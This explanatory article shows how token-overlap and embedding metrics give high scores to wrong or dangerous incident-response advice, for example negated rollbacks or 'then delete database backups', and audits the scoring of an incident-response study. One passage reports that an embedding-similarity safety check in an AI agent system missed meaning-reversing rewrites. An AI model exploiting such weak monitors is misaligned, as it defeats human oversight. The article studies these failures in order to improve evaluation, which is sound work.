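# Scoring AI answers by token overlap with a reference: how correct keywords can earn credit for wrong actions

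## How scoring by token overlap works

Token-overlap scoring grades a written answer by counting the words it shares with a reference answer, a text already accepted as correct. Researchers use it to score translations, summaries and, more recently, the advice AI systems give engineers when software breaks. Drammeh (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, simulated the failure of a login service and scored language models' advice against a nine-word reference: "rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 verify database connection pool". Suppose a model had answered "do not rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 just verify database connection pool". This answer contains all nine reference words, so the overlap is 100 per cent, even though an engineer who followed it would leave the faulty software running.

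Readers need a few terms from IT operations to see why the advice is bad. An incident is an unplanned event that makes a service fail or slow down for its users. In Drammeh's scenario, engineers have just deployed version 2.4.0 of the authentication service, and 45 per cent of login requests now end in an error. The root cause is the underlying fault, which in the study's sample diagnosis is that the new version leaks database connections until none are free. A mitigation is an action that stops the harm, and engineers often take it before anyone has found the root cause. A rollback is a mitigation that replaces the new version with an earlier one, here v2.3.0. It should end the errors, though somebody still has to repair the leak. It is the right move only because the new version caused the errors, and it would not have helped if the database itself had failed.

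### Precision, recall and F1

A token is the unit of text that a scorer compares. Drammeh's program converts text to lower case and splits it at the spaces, so a token there is roughly a word. Under this rule, "auth-service" is a single token, "v2.3.0" followed by a full stop does not match "v2.3.0" without one, and an answer that has "roll back" as two words gets no credit for "rollback".

Once both texts are lists of tokens, there are two natural things to divide by:

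precision P = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the answer

recall R = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the reference

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Precision is the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's tokens that also occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. The invented answer has twelve tokens, including all nine from the reference, so its precision is 9/12, or 0.75, its recall is 9/9, or 1.00, and its F1 is 0.86.

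Drammeh's overlap ratio measures only recall. Recall doesn't penalize extra words, so a model that listed every action it could think of would score well. F1 does penalize extra words, but it penalizes them all equally. The words "do", "not" and "just" together lower the invented answer's score from 1.00 to 0.86, as would any three other extra words.

### Exact match, BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR

Exact match is the strictest overlap score. An answer gets 1 if it is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. It suits question answering when the expected answer is a name, a date or a short phrase.

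IBM researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 for machine translation. It works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The usual version computes precision four times, for single words and for runs of two, three and four, and counts a repeated word no more often than the reference contains it. It then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions. Precision by itself would favour very short outputs (a single correct word has a precision of 1), so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty:

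BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

Here r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer. For the invented answer, the four precisions are 9/12, 7/11, 5/10 and 3/9. No brevity penalty applies, so the BLEU score is 0.53.

According to *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005), BLEU has no recall term because translation test sets often supply several references for each sentence, and it is unclear what recall against all of them at once would mean. The paper also notes that BLEU was designed for totals over a whole test set. BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its parts is zero, so a good translation of a single sentence scores zero if it shares no four-word run with the reference. This has little effect on a total over thousands of sentences, but incident advice comes one answer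 at a time.

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004, is a family of scores for automatic summaries. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) says that ROUGE emphasizes recall more than BLEU does. This suits summaries, where the concern is usually what has been left out. The variant ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall, dividing it by the length of the answer gives precision, and software commonly reports the F1 of the two. In the invented answer, all nine reference words occur in the right order. The extra word "just" falls between them, but gaps are allowed, so ROUGE-L is 0.86, the same as plain F1.

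Banerjee and Lavie built METEOR for machine translation too, but with single sentences in mind. It pairs each word of the output with at most one word of the reference, in three passes. The first pass pairs identical words, the second pairs words with the same stem ("connections" with "connection"), and the third pairs synonyms. Precision and recall then go into a mean that leans heavily towards recall, and a penalty lowers the result when the matched words are scattered:

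F_mean = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)

penalty = 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matched words)³

METEOR = F_mean × (1 − penalty)

A chunk is a stretch of matched words that are adjacent in both texts. The invented answer has two chunks among nine matched words, so the penalty is about half a per cent and the METEOR score is 0.96. METEOR's heavy weight on recall is based on experiment. On a Chinese-to-English test, recall alone had a correlation of 0.941 with people's ratings of seven translation systems, compared with 0.752 for precision alone. For individual sentences, however, the full METEOR score had a correlation of only 0.331.

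Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that users of these scores often overlook their origins. BLEU was first validated on Chinese-to-English translation and ROUGE on summaries from a series of evaluation conferences, and both validations compared whole systems. This history matters for operations because translations and summaries have a source text that determines what they should contain. Whether a rollback is the right advice depends instead on the state of a running system, which is not in either of the texts the scorer compares.

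### From a score to a verdict

All of these scores except exact match are continuous, but people using them generally want to know whether the answer was correct, so someone has to choose a threshold. That choice matters more than it seems to.

Drammeh's study divides token overlap into five bands, each with a set credit for correctness. An overlap of 70 per cent or more earns full credit and is labelled "matches known solution". An overlap of 50 to 69 per cent earns 0.75, on the assumption that the answer addresses the root cause in a different way. From 30 to 49 per cent, an answer earns 0.50 for addressing a symptom and not the cause. From 10 to 29 per cent, it earns 0.25 as tangentially related, and anything lower earns zero as "unrelated or harmful". Drammeh then combines this credit with ratings for feasibility and specificity, and counts a recommendation as "actionable" if the total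 is above 0.5.

The glosses describe causes and harm, but the score only counts shared words. With a nine-word reference, the score is also rather coarse. Six shared words give 67 per cent and seven give 78, so adding the word "to" can move an answer from "alternative approach" to "known solution".

A false pass is a wrong or unsafe answer that meets the score threshold. A false fail is a right answer that falls below it, usually because its wording differs from the reference. The invented answer is a false pass. An example of a false fail is "revert the login service to the previous release and check whether db connections are leaking", which gives the same advice as the reference but shares only the token "to" with it. The table gives the results for both answers, using unsmoothed BLEU and only the first two passes of METEOR.

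| Score | Wrong answer in the reference's words | Right answer in other words |
|---|---|---|
| Token recall | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Token F1 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU | 0.53 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| METEOR | 0.96 | 0.10 |

Raising the pass threshold normally rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. For this pair, any threshold low enough to accept the right answer also accepts the wrong one, because the wrong answer scores far higher on every continuous metric in the table. Exact match rejects the wrong answer only because it rejects everything that isn't a copy of the reference.

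A false fail makes a system look worse than it is, which is unfair to its developers and may mislead a buyer, while a false pass can lead someone to carry out the wrong action on a live service. Drammeh concedes that even a recommendation with a total score of 0.7 may be "technically correct but contextually inappropriate".

### Newer ways of scoring

Embedding-based scores are designed to depend less on exact wording. They turn each text into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measure how close the lists are. BERTScore, from 2020, does this for each word in its context. These scores help with paraphrase, but Oliva and colleagues warn that two sentences can still score as similar when they differ only by a negation.

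A model judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's answer, with or without a reference answer. Rewording the prompt can change the grade. A rubric is a written list of criteria with points for each, and a person or a model judge can apply it.

### Why overlap scores remain in use

The most obvious reason to use overlap scores is that they cost less than human ratings. An overlap score needs only a reference and a few lines of code, whereas human rating needs people, and technical subjects need experts, who have limited time. Overlap scores are also repeatable, because the same two texts and the same settings always give the same number. Celikyilmaz and colleagues add that a familiar score lets researchers compare a new model with earlier ones on the same task. This makes BLEU hard to give up, since researchers who stop using it can no longer compare their results with twenty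 years of published ones.

Habit seems to be much of the reason researchers use token-overlap scores. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, read 110 conference papers from 2023 by hand and found 634 uses of automatic scores, with BLEU and ROUGE the most common. The papers gave no reason for 76.9 per cent of those uses, and for another 10.3 per cent the reason was that earlier work had done the same. Most papers that used BLEU also gave no details of the implementation, even though scores from different implementations cannot be compared.

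A larger and more recent count shows that the use of token-overlap metrics is slowly declining. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four major conferences between 2020 and 2025, checked samples by hand, and analysed 3,334 papers on text generation. BLEU appeared in 88.6 per cent of machine translation papers in 2020 and 61.8 per cent in 2025. Exact match still appeared in 27.1 per cent of question-answering papers in 2025, even though models now tend to answer in free-form prose. The use of language models as judges rose from under 1 per cent of papers before 2023 to 46 per cent in 2025, overtaking human evaluation, which fell from 51 per cent in 2020 to 43 per cent in 2025.

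Yang and colleagues say overlap scores persist partly because of the datasets. Older datasets typically supply one reference per item, and counting the words an answer shares with it is fast and deterministic. They also find that authors seldom replace overlap scores with newer ones and mostly report both.

These figures cover only prose. The survey excluded code generation and database queries because one can run the output to see whether it works. Incident advice falls between the two groups because it is usually written as prose, but much of it consists of commands and version changes that an engineer could try on a test system.

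## What overlap scores cannot tell apart

An engineer could not tell from the scores alone which of the four answers in the table below would end the login failure. The scores compare each answer with Drammeh's reference, "rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 verify database connection pool". Version 2.4.0 is the faulty one. As before, ROUGE-L is the F1 version and BLEU is unsmoothed.

| Answer | Result if an engineer follows it | Recall | F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
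|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rollback database deployment to v2.3.0 verify auth-service connection pool | Changes the wrong system | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| do not rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 verify database connection pool | Leaves the faulty version running | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| rollback auth-service deployment to v2.4.0 verify database connection pool | Reinstalls the faulty version | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
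| kubectl rollout undo deployment/auth-service | Restores the last good version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer that rolls back the database has the same words as the reference, with "auth-service" and "database" swapped. Recall and F1 ignore word order, so both are 1.00. ROUGE-L is lower because only seven of the nine words still occur in the same order. BLEU falls furthest because a misplaced word also breaks the runs of words that contain it. The answer matches all nine single words but only four of the eight two-word runs, two of the seven three-word runs and one of the six four-word runs, so its BLEU score is (1 × 4/8 × 2/7 × 1/6)^(1/4), or 0.39.

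Putting "do not" in front adds two words but leaves the reference's word sequence intact. Recall stays at 1.00, precision is 9/11, and the four BLEU precisions are 9/11, 8/10, 7/9 and 6/8, which give a score of 0.79. Naming the wrong version instead changes one word in nine, which gives BLEU precisions of 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6 and a score of 0.60.

The only answer that would help, a `kubectl rollout undo` command, scores zero. Kubectl is the command-line tool for Kubernetes, which is software for running services across a group of machines. According to the Kubernetes reference page *kubectl rollout undo*, the command restores the previous deployment, which in this incident is v2.3.0. The answer omits the connection pool check, so a strict marker might deduct something, but it performs the step that ends the errors.

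That zero depends on splitting the text only at spaces, which makes "deployment/auth-service" a single token. A scorer that also splits at punctuation would find "deployment", "auth" and "service" in the command and give it a recall of 3/12, or 0.25. But the same rule splits "v2.3.0" into "v2", "3" and "0", two of which also occur in "v2.4.0", so the recall of the answer with the faulty version would rise from 0.89 to 0.92.

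The scoring bands in Drammeh's study give all three wrong answers full credit for correctness and put the command in the band for "unrelated or harmful" advice.

### Harmful and harmless changes at the same price

Word counts could still be useful if harmful changes lowered the score more than harmless ones. The next table tests this with pairs of changes to the reference. In each pair, the first change does real damage and the second does little or none.

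| Change to the reference | Effect | Recall | F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "v2.4.0" in place of "v2.3.0" | Reinstalls the faulty version | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| "check" in place of "verify" | None | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Leave out "auth-service" | Names no service to roll back | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Leave out "to" | None | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Add "then delete database backups" | Destroys the backups | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
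| Add "then watch error rates" | A sensible precaution | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| "do not" before "rollback" | Leaves the faulty version running | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| "do not" before "verify" | Skips a check | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Exchange "auth-service" and "database" | Changes the wrong system | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Put the check before the rollback | Delays the fix | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

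The wrong version number lowers all four scores by as much as a synonym for "verify" does. A token either matches or it doesn't, so v2.4.0 is no closer to the reference than v9.9.9, and the version number that determines whether logins work has the same weight as "to". Pöttgen, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *From Issues to Insights*, with a system that explains how software behaves from its bug reports and feature discussions. They considered BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore and another embedding-based score, and rejected them all because the scores often penalized valid paraphrases and missed small factual errors, such as a file limit of "500MB" instead of "50MB". On a word count, that tenfold error is one mismatched token. The paper doesn't report how large the effect was.

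Omissions work the same way. Without "auth-service", an engineer doesn't know what to roll back, yet the answer gets a higher BLEU score than one missing only "to", because "to" sits in the middle of the reference, where its absence breaks more runs. Position matters for negation too. "Do not" at the front of the answer cancels the rollback but breaks no run. Before "verify", it cancels only a check, but it splits the sentence in two and lowers BLEU by 0.20. If the reference contained a prohibition, such as "do not restart database", an answer could drop the "not" and still have three of the four words.

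An answer that ends by deleting the backups gets a perfect recall score, and those four words lower the other three scores no more than four words of good advice would.

The scores conflict only over the order of steps. Recall and F1 are unaffected by it. ROUGE-L scores the answer with reversed steps (0.56) well below the one that rolls back the wrong system (0.78), while BLEU ranks them the other way round. BLEU's ranking happens to be right here, because checking the pool first only causes a delay. If the two steps were backing up a database and then deleting a table, reversing them could lose the data, but BLEU would penalize the reversal just as lightly because the wording within each step would stay intact.

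### What neither text contains

An answer that copies the reference word for word gets a perfect score, but it can still be wrong for the state of the service at that moment. For example, if a rollback is safe at night but unsafe at peak traffic, and the reference recommends it without mentioning traffic, the answer gets the same score in both cases, and that score is wrong in one of them. A better measure of similarity, such as BERTScore or a model judge that sees only the two texts, would not fix this, because traffic isn't among its inputs.

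Traffic matters because updating a service usually takes some of its running copies out of action. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, warns that updating many copies at once can start a cascading failure, in which one overload leads to the next. It advises keeping spare capacity for updates or doing them "off-peak". Restarted copies may also begin with empty caches (stores of recent results), so each request takes more work while fewer copies are serving. A rollback is an update too, so it carries these risks. But the chapter also tells engineers facing a cascading failure to consider reverting recent changes. Peak traffic is therefore a reason to roll back gradually and monitor capacity, but it may not be a reason to wait.

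This problem arises in Drammeh's scenario. One of the study's prompts mentions "peak traffic hours", but the reference doesn't. Adding "in small batches" after the version number to account for the traffic would lower an answer's F1 to 0.86 and its BLEU to 0.53. The earlier answer, which added "do", "not" and "just" to the reference and so advised the engineer against rolling back, has the same scores.

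Mentioning the traffic in the reference would be of limited help. If the reference included "in small batches", it would have twelve words, and an answer without the precaution would still have a recall of 0.75, enough for full credit in Drammeh's bands. Someone would also have to write a new reference for every set of circumstances that changes the right action.

The reference can also be wrong. *The Oracle and The Prism* (Zhang, 2025) gives an example from film recommendations, where a language model had written the reference explanations. One said that *Back to the Future* was based on *The Wizard of Oz* and influenced by *The Phantom Menace*, which came out 14 years later. Against that reference, another false explanation with the same film titles scored far higher on ROUGE-L than a true one that called the film a classic 80s adventure. Zhang reports the scores as 0.75 and 0.15. Counting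 the words gives about 0.56 and 0.06, so the reported scores are too high, but their order is right.

References by human experts have errors as well. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, had clinicians review 40 expert-written medical notes that researchers use as references for AI-written ones. The review confirmed that 32 of the notes had at least one sentence that the patient's conversation didn't support, and that all 40 left out at least one fact that belonged there. The final reviewer could see what a model judge had flagged, which may have raised the counts. An AI system that got these points right would still have lost marks for differing from the reference.

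### Planting errors in real texts

Invented sentences can show that a failure is possible, but they are short and chosen to make the point. Researchers get better evidence by making one known change to a real text and recording how far the score falls.

Gupta and colleagues did this with the same 40 notes. They planted eleven kinds of defect, one at a time, and scored each altered note against its original, so an unaltered note would score 1. On average, no defect lowered ROUGE-1 (ROUGE for single words) by more than 0.030 or BERTScore by more than 0.023. For comparison, deleting 15 per cent of the words at random lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.081.

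| Planted defect | Fall in ROUGE-1 | Fall in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the main complaint as a wordy narrative | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Invent a normal examination finding | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Delete a qualifying phrase | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Change the patient's sex so that it contradicts the chart | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Move a sentence from the plan to the history | 0.000 | 0.017 |

The biggest fall on both scores came from a fault of style. An invented finding, which could lead a doctor to overlook an illness, cost about half as much. Moving a sentence cost nothing on ROUGE-1 because the note still had the same words. The defects were not especially subtle, since model judges that each looked for one kind of defect found most of them, with a median recall of 0.95. (The same judges did much worse at finding the misplaced content that clinicians complained about in real use, so planted defects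 are probably the easy ones.)

Some of this insensitivity is due to length. A wrong version number lowers recall by 0.11 in a nine-word reference. In a 100-word set of instructions it lowers recall by 0.01, and BLEU stays at 0.97 if the wrong word is in the middle. *Excision Score* (2025) makes this point more generally for systems that revise existing text. If the reference is a long unchanged passage plus a short correct edit, and the answer is the same passage plus a wrong edit, then BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and similar scores all approach 1 as the passage grows and the edit stays the same size. The paper cites a 2022 benchmark on updating facts in a text, where a baseline that copied the old text unchanged scored 77.4 out of 100 on ROUGE.

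Token overlap seems to be an especially bad measure for operations tasks. A fix is often one line in a long configuration file, so a model that returned the file unchanged would score close to the maximum.

Shuffling the words is a cruder test. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) permuted the words of machine-written summaries and found that ROUGE-1 gave the scrambled and original versions the same score, because it ignores word order. ROUGE-2, which counts two-word runs, did best on this test. Counting longer runs therefore captures some information about order, but as the rollback example showed, it lowers the score for displaced words whether or not the displacement matters.

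Harmless changes need testing too, because a score that fell after every change would also be useless. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) reworded 33 correct answers from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, without changing their meaning. BLEU similarity to the closest correct reference fell from 97.0 to 69.2 and ROUGE-1 from 100.0 to 88.9, while exact match rejected every reworded answer. The texts and their lengths differ from those in the medical study, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, the 11-point fall in ROUGE-1 from harmless rewording is several times larger than the 3-point maximum for a planted medical defect.

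TruthfulQA's own procedure was less affected by the rewording. It compares each answer with wrong references as well as right ones and marks it correct if it is closer to a right one, so the verdict could stay the same even when similarity to the correct reference fell. This would help in the rollback example if "rollback auth-service deployment to v2.4.0 verify database connection pool" were listed as a wrong reference, because a model that gave that answer would match it perfectly. But someone has to anticipate each mistake, and there are a great many ways to be wrong about a production system.

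### Embedding-based scores under the same edits

BERTScore and its relatives cope better with paraphrase, but on small edits that reverse the meaning they can do worse than plain word counts.

The clearest test comes from *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026), which made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, one per sentence. Each edit changed the law but left the sentence reading well. "Must" became "may", "insured" became "insurer", "before" became "after", an amount grew tenfold, or a negation disappeared. These edits are close to the failures in the rollback example. Token Jaccard is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. It averaged 0.93 between the original and edited sentences.

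Raw scores on different scales are hard to compare, so Baral measured each fall against the range that the scorer actually uses:

margin = (score for an identical pair − score for the edited pair) ÷ (score for an identical pair − score for an unrelated pair)

A scorer that gave the reversed sentence the same score as an unrelated sentence would have a margin of 1, and one that gave the same score before and after the reversal would have a margin of 0.

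| Scorer | Identical | Reversed | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE, a sentence embedding | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore, with a French model | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Model judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Entailment model, both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |

All seven embedding-based scores in the test had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, smaller than the margin for simple word overlap. They ranked the identical sentence above the reversed one every time, but the gap is so small that any threshold loose enough to allow normal rewording will also accept the reversed sentence.

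The entailment model did much better. It estimates whether one sentence follows from another, and Baral ran it in both directions and kept the lower result. But its training data is full of negations and opposites, and Baral concedes that its scores may reflect the familiar form of these edits. Averaged over the 13 scorers in the study, the margin was 0.333 for dropping a negation, 0.256 for multiplying an amount by ten, and only 0.035 for swapping insurer and insured. That swap, the legal equivalent of rolling back the database instead of the login service, was among the hardest errors to detect, although the figure comes from just 14 sentences.

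Results in other fields are mostly similar. In a translation study, *REBEAL* (2026), when the corruption was a swapped entity, BERTScore scored the corrupted text higher than the clean one in 95 per cent of cases, and chrF, which compares runs of characters, did so in 98 per cent. When the corruption reversed a statement, BERTScore scored the clean text higher 95 per cent of the time, but by an average of only 0.011. Two metrics trained to judge translations, xCOMET and MetricX, made fewer errors overall.

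*SITAR* (2026), a study of speech recognition, deleted a single "not" from each of a handful of illustrative transcript sentences and reports BERTScores of 0.95 to 0.99. In one example, reversing whether a person would attend a meeting lowered the score less than reversing whether they were free for lunch. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of false scientific answers, reports that, in preliminary checks, BERTScore stayed above 0.85 for plausible answers with inverted facts.

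Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, suggests why false passes and false fails occur together. A writer usually reverses an instruction by changing or adding a word or two, but replaces nearly all the words to restate it faithfully in fresh language. In Frias's test sentences, reversals had a token Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for full restatements. A similarity threshold therefore tends to accept the reversal and reject the restatement.

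Frias also audited a safety check in a working system of AI agents. The check turned an instruction and its rewritten version into embeddings and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity, a measure of closeness with a maximum of 1, fell below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of the 56 rewrites Frias tested that broke the meaning. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for trial participants with chest tightness, and scored 0.96. A stricter threshold would not have fixed the problem, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, within the broken rewrites' range of 0.832 to 0.9997.

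LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building AI applications, includes an answer grader that works on the same principle and accepts answers that score at least 0.8. In Frias's tests with nine embedding set-ups, it accepted between 42.5 and 85 per cent of the wrong answers.

Embeddings may be able to represent a reversal. Frias points out that most tests compare reversals that are close in wording with paraphrases that are distant, which makes embeddings look worse than they are. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with about the same word overlap, the two best embedding models separated them fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. (AUROC is the chance that a scorer ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But the best threshold shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on word overlap, so no fixed cut-off worked well. The study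 was also small, with ten pairs for each combination and a single annotator.

Baral's test also lacks matched paraphrases, and the first table has the same imbalance, with three wrong answers that nearly copy the reference and one right answer in different words. The imbalance doesn't change the conclusion for token recall, because a right answer and a wrong one with the same number of reference words get the same recall by definition.

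### Length and repetition

Overlap scores also depend on the answer's length, which has little to do with correctness. If an answer of n tokens contains all m tokens of the reference in order, its recall is 1 and its precision is m/n, so F1 and ROUGE-L both equal 2m ÷ (m + n). With a pass mark of 0.3, the answer can be at most about 5.7 times as long as the reference. An answer scored against the nine-word rollback reference would fail if it were longer than 51 words, even if it contained every reference word in order.

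*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines methods for detecting false answers from language models. Researchers had tested many of these methods by counting an answer as false if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below that threshold, whether or not they were true. This happens because, under the ROUGE-L formula, a 100-token answer needs a reference of at least 18 tokens to reach 0.3, and references in question answering are often a name or a date.

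The paper's appendix has an example of each kind of error. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a twelve-word sentence that gave the author and the publication date, 1813. The reference was just "1813", so the reply's F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and it fails. Asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had, a model answered "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.50 and the wrong answer passes. Length penalties, as in the first example, were the most frequent error the paper found.

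Answer length alone was a good predictor of which answers ROUGE-L labelled false. When Mistral answered without examples, a "detector" that measured only answer length had an average AUROC of 0.91 against ROUGE-L's labels, but 0.64 against a model judge's. Showing Mistral five examples of short answers raised its accuracy on a set of trivia questions from 29.0 to 53.8 per cent by ROUGE, but only from 64.8 to 69.7 per cent by the model judge. Most of the improvement in the ROUGE score probably came from the change in format.

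The paper also reports an experiment that repeated sentences in the answers without changing the facts. With answers still labeled true or false by ROUGE, one detector's AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on one dataset after four repetitions, and it rose on the two others as well. This is probably because repetition pushed more answers below the ROUGE threshold and the detector was also partly tracking length.

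Under the scoring formulas, repeating a correct answer lowers its scores. A perfect answer to the rollback reference, given twice in a row, has an F1 of 0.67 and a BLEU of 0.45. Its F1 is lower than that of all three wrong answers in the first table.

Embedding-based scores have this problem too. *RECOM* (2026) used BERTScore to compare five models' answers to questions from Reddit. The largest gap between two models was 0.53 standard deviations, but it shrank to 0.11 after a statistical correction for word count, so most of the apparent difference in quality came from length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, BERTScore agreed with the model judge less well than ROUGE did when the models answered without examples.

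Recall is the exception, since extra words can't lower it. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) scored 171,228 answers from models that had received varying numbers of retrieved documents. With more documents, the answers got longer, and F1 and exact match drifted down. Recall held steady or rose, and it closely followed the verdicts of a model judge. Recall therefore seems to be the better choice for short factual answers, but it is harder to recommend for incident advice, because adding "then delete database backups" to an answer with perfect recall doesn't lower its score.

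## An incident-response study scored by word overlap

The nine-word rollback reference comes from a study by Drammeh, an independent researcher, that mainly tested whether a language model gives better advice during an incident when it works through several prompts instead of one. The paper appeared in November 2025 and was revised in January 2026. It reports that every answer from the several-prompt system counted as "actionable", compared with 1.7 per cent from the single-prompt system, and that correctness was 140 times higher. A program produced all of these figures, and no engineer rated any of the answers.

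### One incident, two ways of prompting

The study reports 348 trials, all of the same login failure. Of these, 116 used no language model. They represent an engineer reading dashboards by hand, and each consists of a time drawn at random around two minutes, with no advice to score. The model got a single prompt in another 116 trials and three prompts in a row in the remaining 116. Drammeh dropped one single-prompt trial that hung for 67 minutes, which left 231 answers to compare.

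Both systems ran on TinyLlama, a very small language model with about 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Drammeh chose it to make the study cheap and easy to reproduce. One system used a single prompt that listed the symptoms and requested a root cause, remedies with specific commands and an assessment of the risks. The other, which Drammeh calls "multi-agent", split the same job into three prompts, the first for the root cause, the second for remedies based on that diagnosis, and the third for the risks of those remedies. Each "agent" was one call to the same model, and an ordinary program assembled the replies. Both systems took roughly 40 seconds, so the paper's case for the three prompts is based on quality.

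The prompts differed in their instructions as well as their number. The second prompt in the chain asked for version numbers and gave kubectl and systemctl as examples of commands, while the single prompt asked only for "specific commands". The scoring program gave credit for version numbers and the names of those tools, so a fairer test would have put the same instructions in the single prompt.

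The reference rolls back to v2.3.0, but as printed, neither the single prompt nor the chain's second prompt contains that version. Only the third prompt does, and by then the model has already written its remedies. The printed prompts may be shortened, since the scenario that all the trials shared includes v2.3.0 as the last stable release. If they are complete, the model had to guess the version.

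### The Decision Quality score

Drammeh scored each answer from 0 to 1 on a measure called Decision Quality:

DQ = 0.40 × validity + 0.30 × specificity + 0.30 × correctness

Validity is the share of an answer's actions that are technically feasible. An action is invalid if it contains an impossible value such as "CPU at 500%", contradicts itself or has a malformed command. Validity does not measure whether the action would help.

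The program scores specificity by searching each action for certain patterns. A version number or an exact command earns 1.0, a named service without a version earns 0.67, a generic phrase such as "rollback recent deployment" earns 0.33, and a vague one such as "check logs" earns 0.

Correctness is token recall against the reference, converted into credit through the five bands. Since the reference has nine different words, the bands come down to a count:

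| Reference words in the action | Credit | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | 1.00 | "matches known solution" |
| 5 or 6 | 0.75 | "addresses root cause, alternative approach" |
| 3 or 4 | 0.50 | "addresses symptom, not cause" |
| 1 or 2 | 0.25 | "tangentially related" |
| 0 | 0 | "unrelated or harmful" |

The program scores each action for specificity and correctness, then averages the scores over the actions. An answer counts as actionable if its DQ is above 0.5. The results were as follows.

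| | Single prompt | Three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Specificity | 0.007 | 0.557 |
| Correctness | 0.003 | 0.417 |
| DQ | 0.403 | 0.692 |
| Actionable answers | 2 of 115 | 116 of 116 |

### Passing with no correctness at all

Validity was 1.0 in every trial, so every answer started with 0.40. To pass, an answer needed more than 0.10 from specificity and correctness, so those two scores had to add up to more than one third.

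Specificity alone was enough for the three-prompt system's answers to count as actionable. It was 0.557 in every trial, and 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.557 is 0.567. All 116 answers would have passed even if none had shared a word with the reference. So the 100 per cent figure is not evidence that the advice was right, even by the paper's own measure of correctness.

Drammeh gave validity the most weight because invalid actions do more harm in production than vague ones. That reason is sensible, but validity never varied here, so it couldn't help tell the two systems apart and mostly made the threshold easier to reach. Without validity, and with the other two components weighted equally, the three-prompt system would score 0.487 in every trial, and its share of actionable answers would fall from 100 per cent to zero. Anyone who dropped validity would probably lower the threshold as well. Still, a result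 that can depend this much on the weights needs a check with other weights, and the paper doesn't report one.

### Right answers in pieces

The correctness score has a different problem, which puts the better system at a disadvantage. The reference describes two steps, a rollback and a check of the connection pool, but the program compares each action with the whole reference. If a model copies the reference exactly but lists the steps separately, "Rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0" has five of the nine words and earns 0.75, while "Verify database connection pool" has the other four and earns 0.50. The mean is 0.625, but the same answer written on one line would have earned 1.00.

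Longer plans score lower. The three-prompt system gave three actions per answer, and a three-action plan that uses each reference word only once can't score above 0.50 for correctness, however good the plan is. A score of 0.417 is high relative to that maximum.

The paper prints one representative answer from each system. The single prompt produced "Investigate recent changes" and "Review system metrics". The three prompts produced three actions. The first was "Rollback auth-service to v2.3.0 using kubectl rollout undo". The second began "Verify database connection pool" and named the setting that limits the number of connections. The third was to watch the error rate for five minutes "post-rollback".

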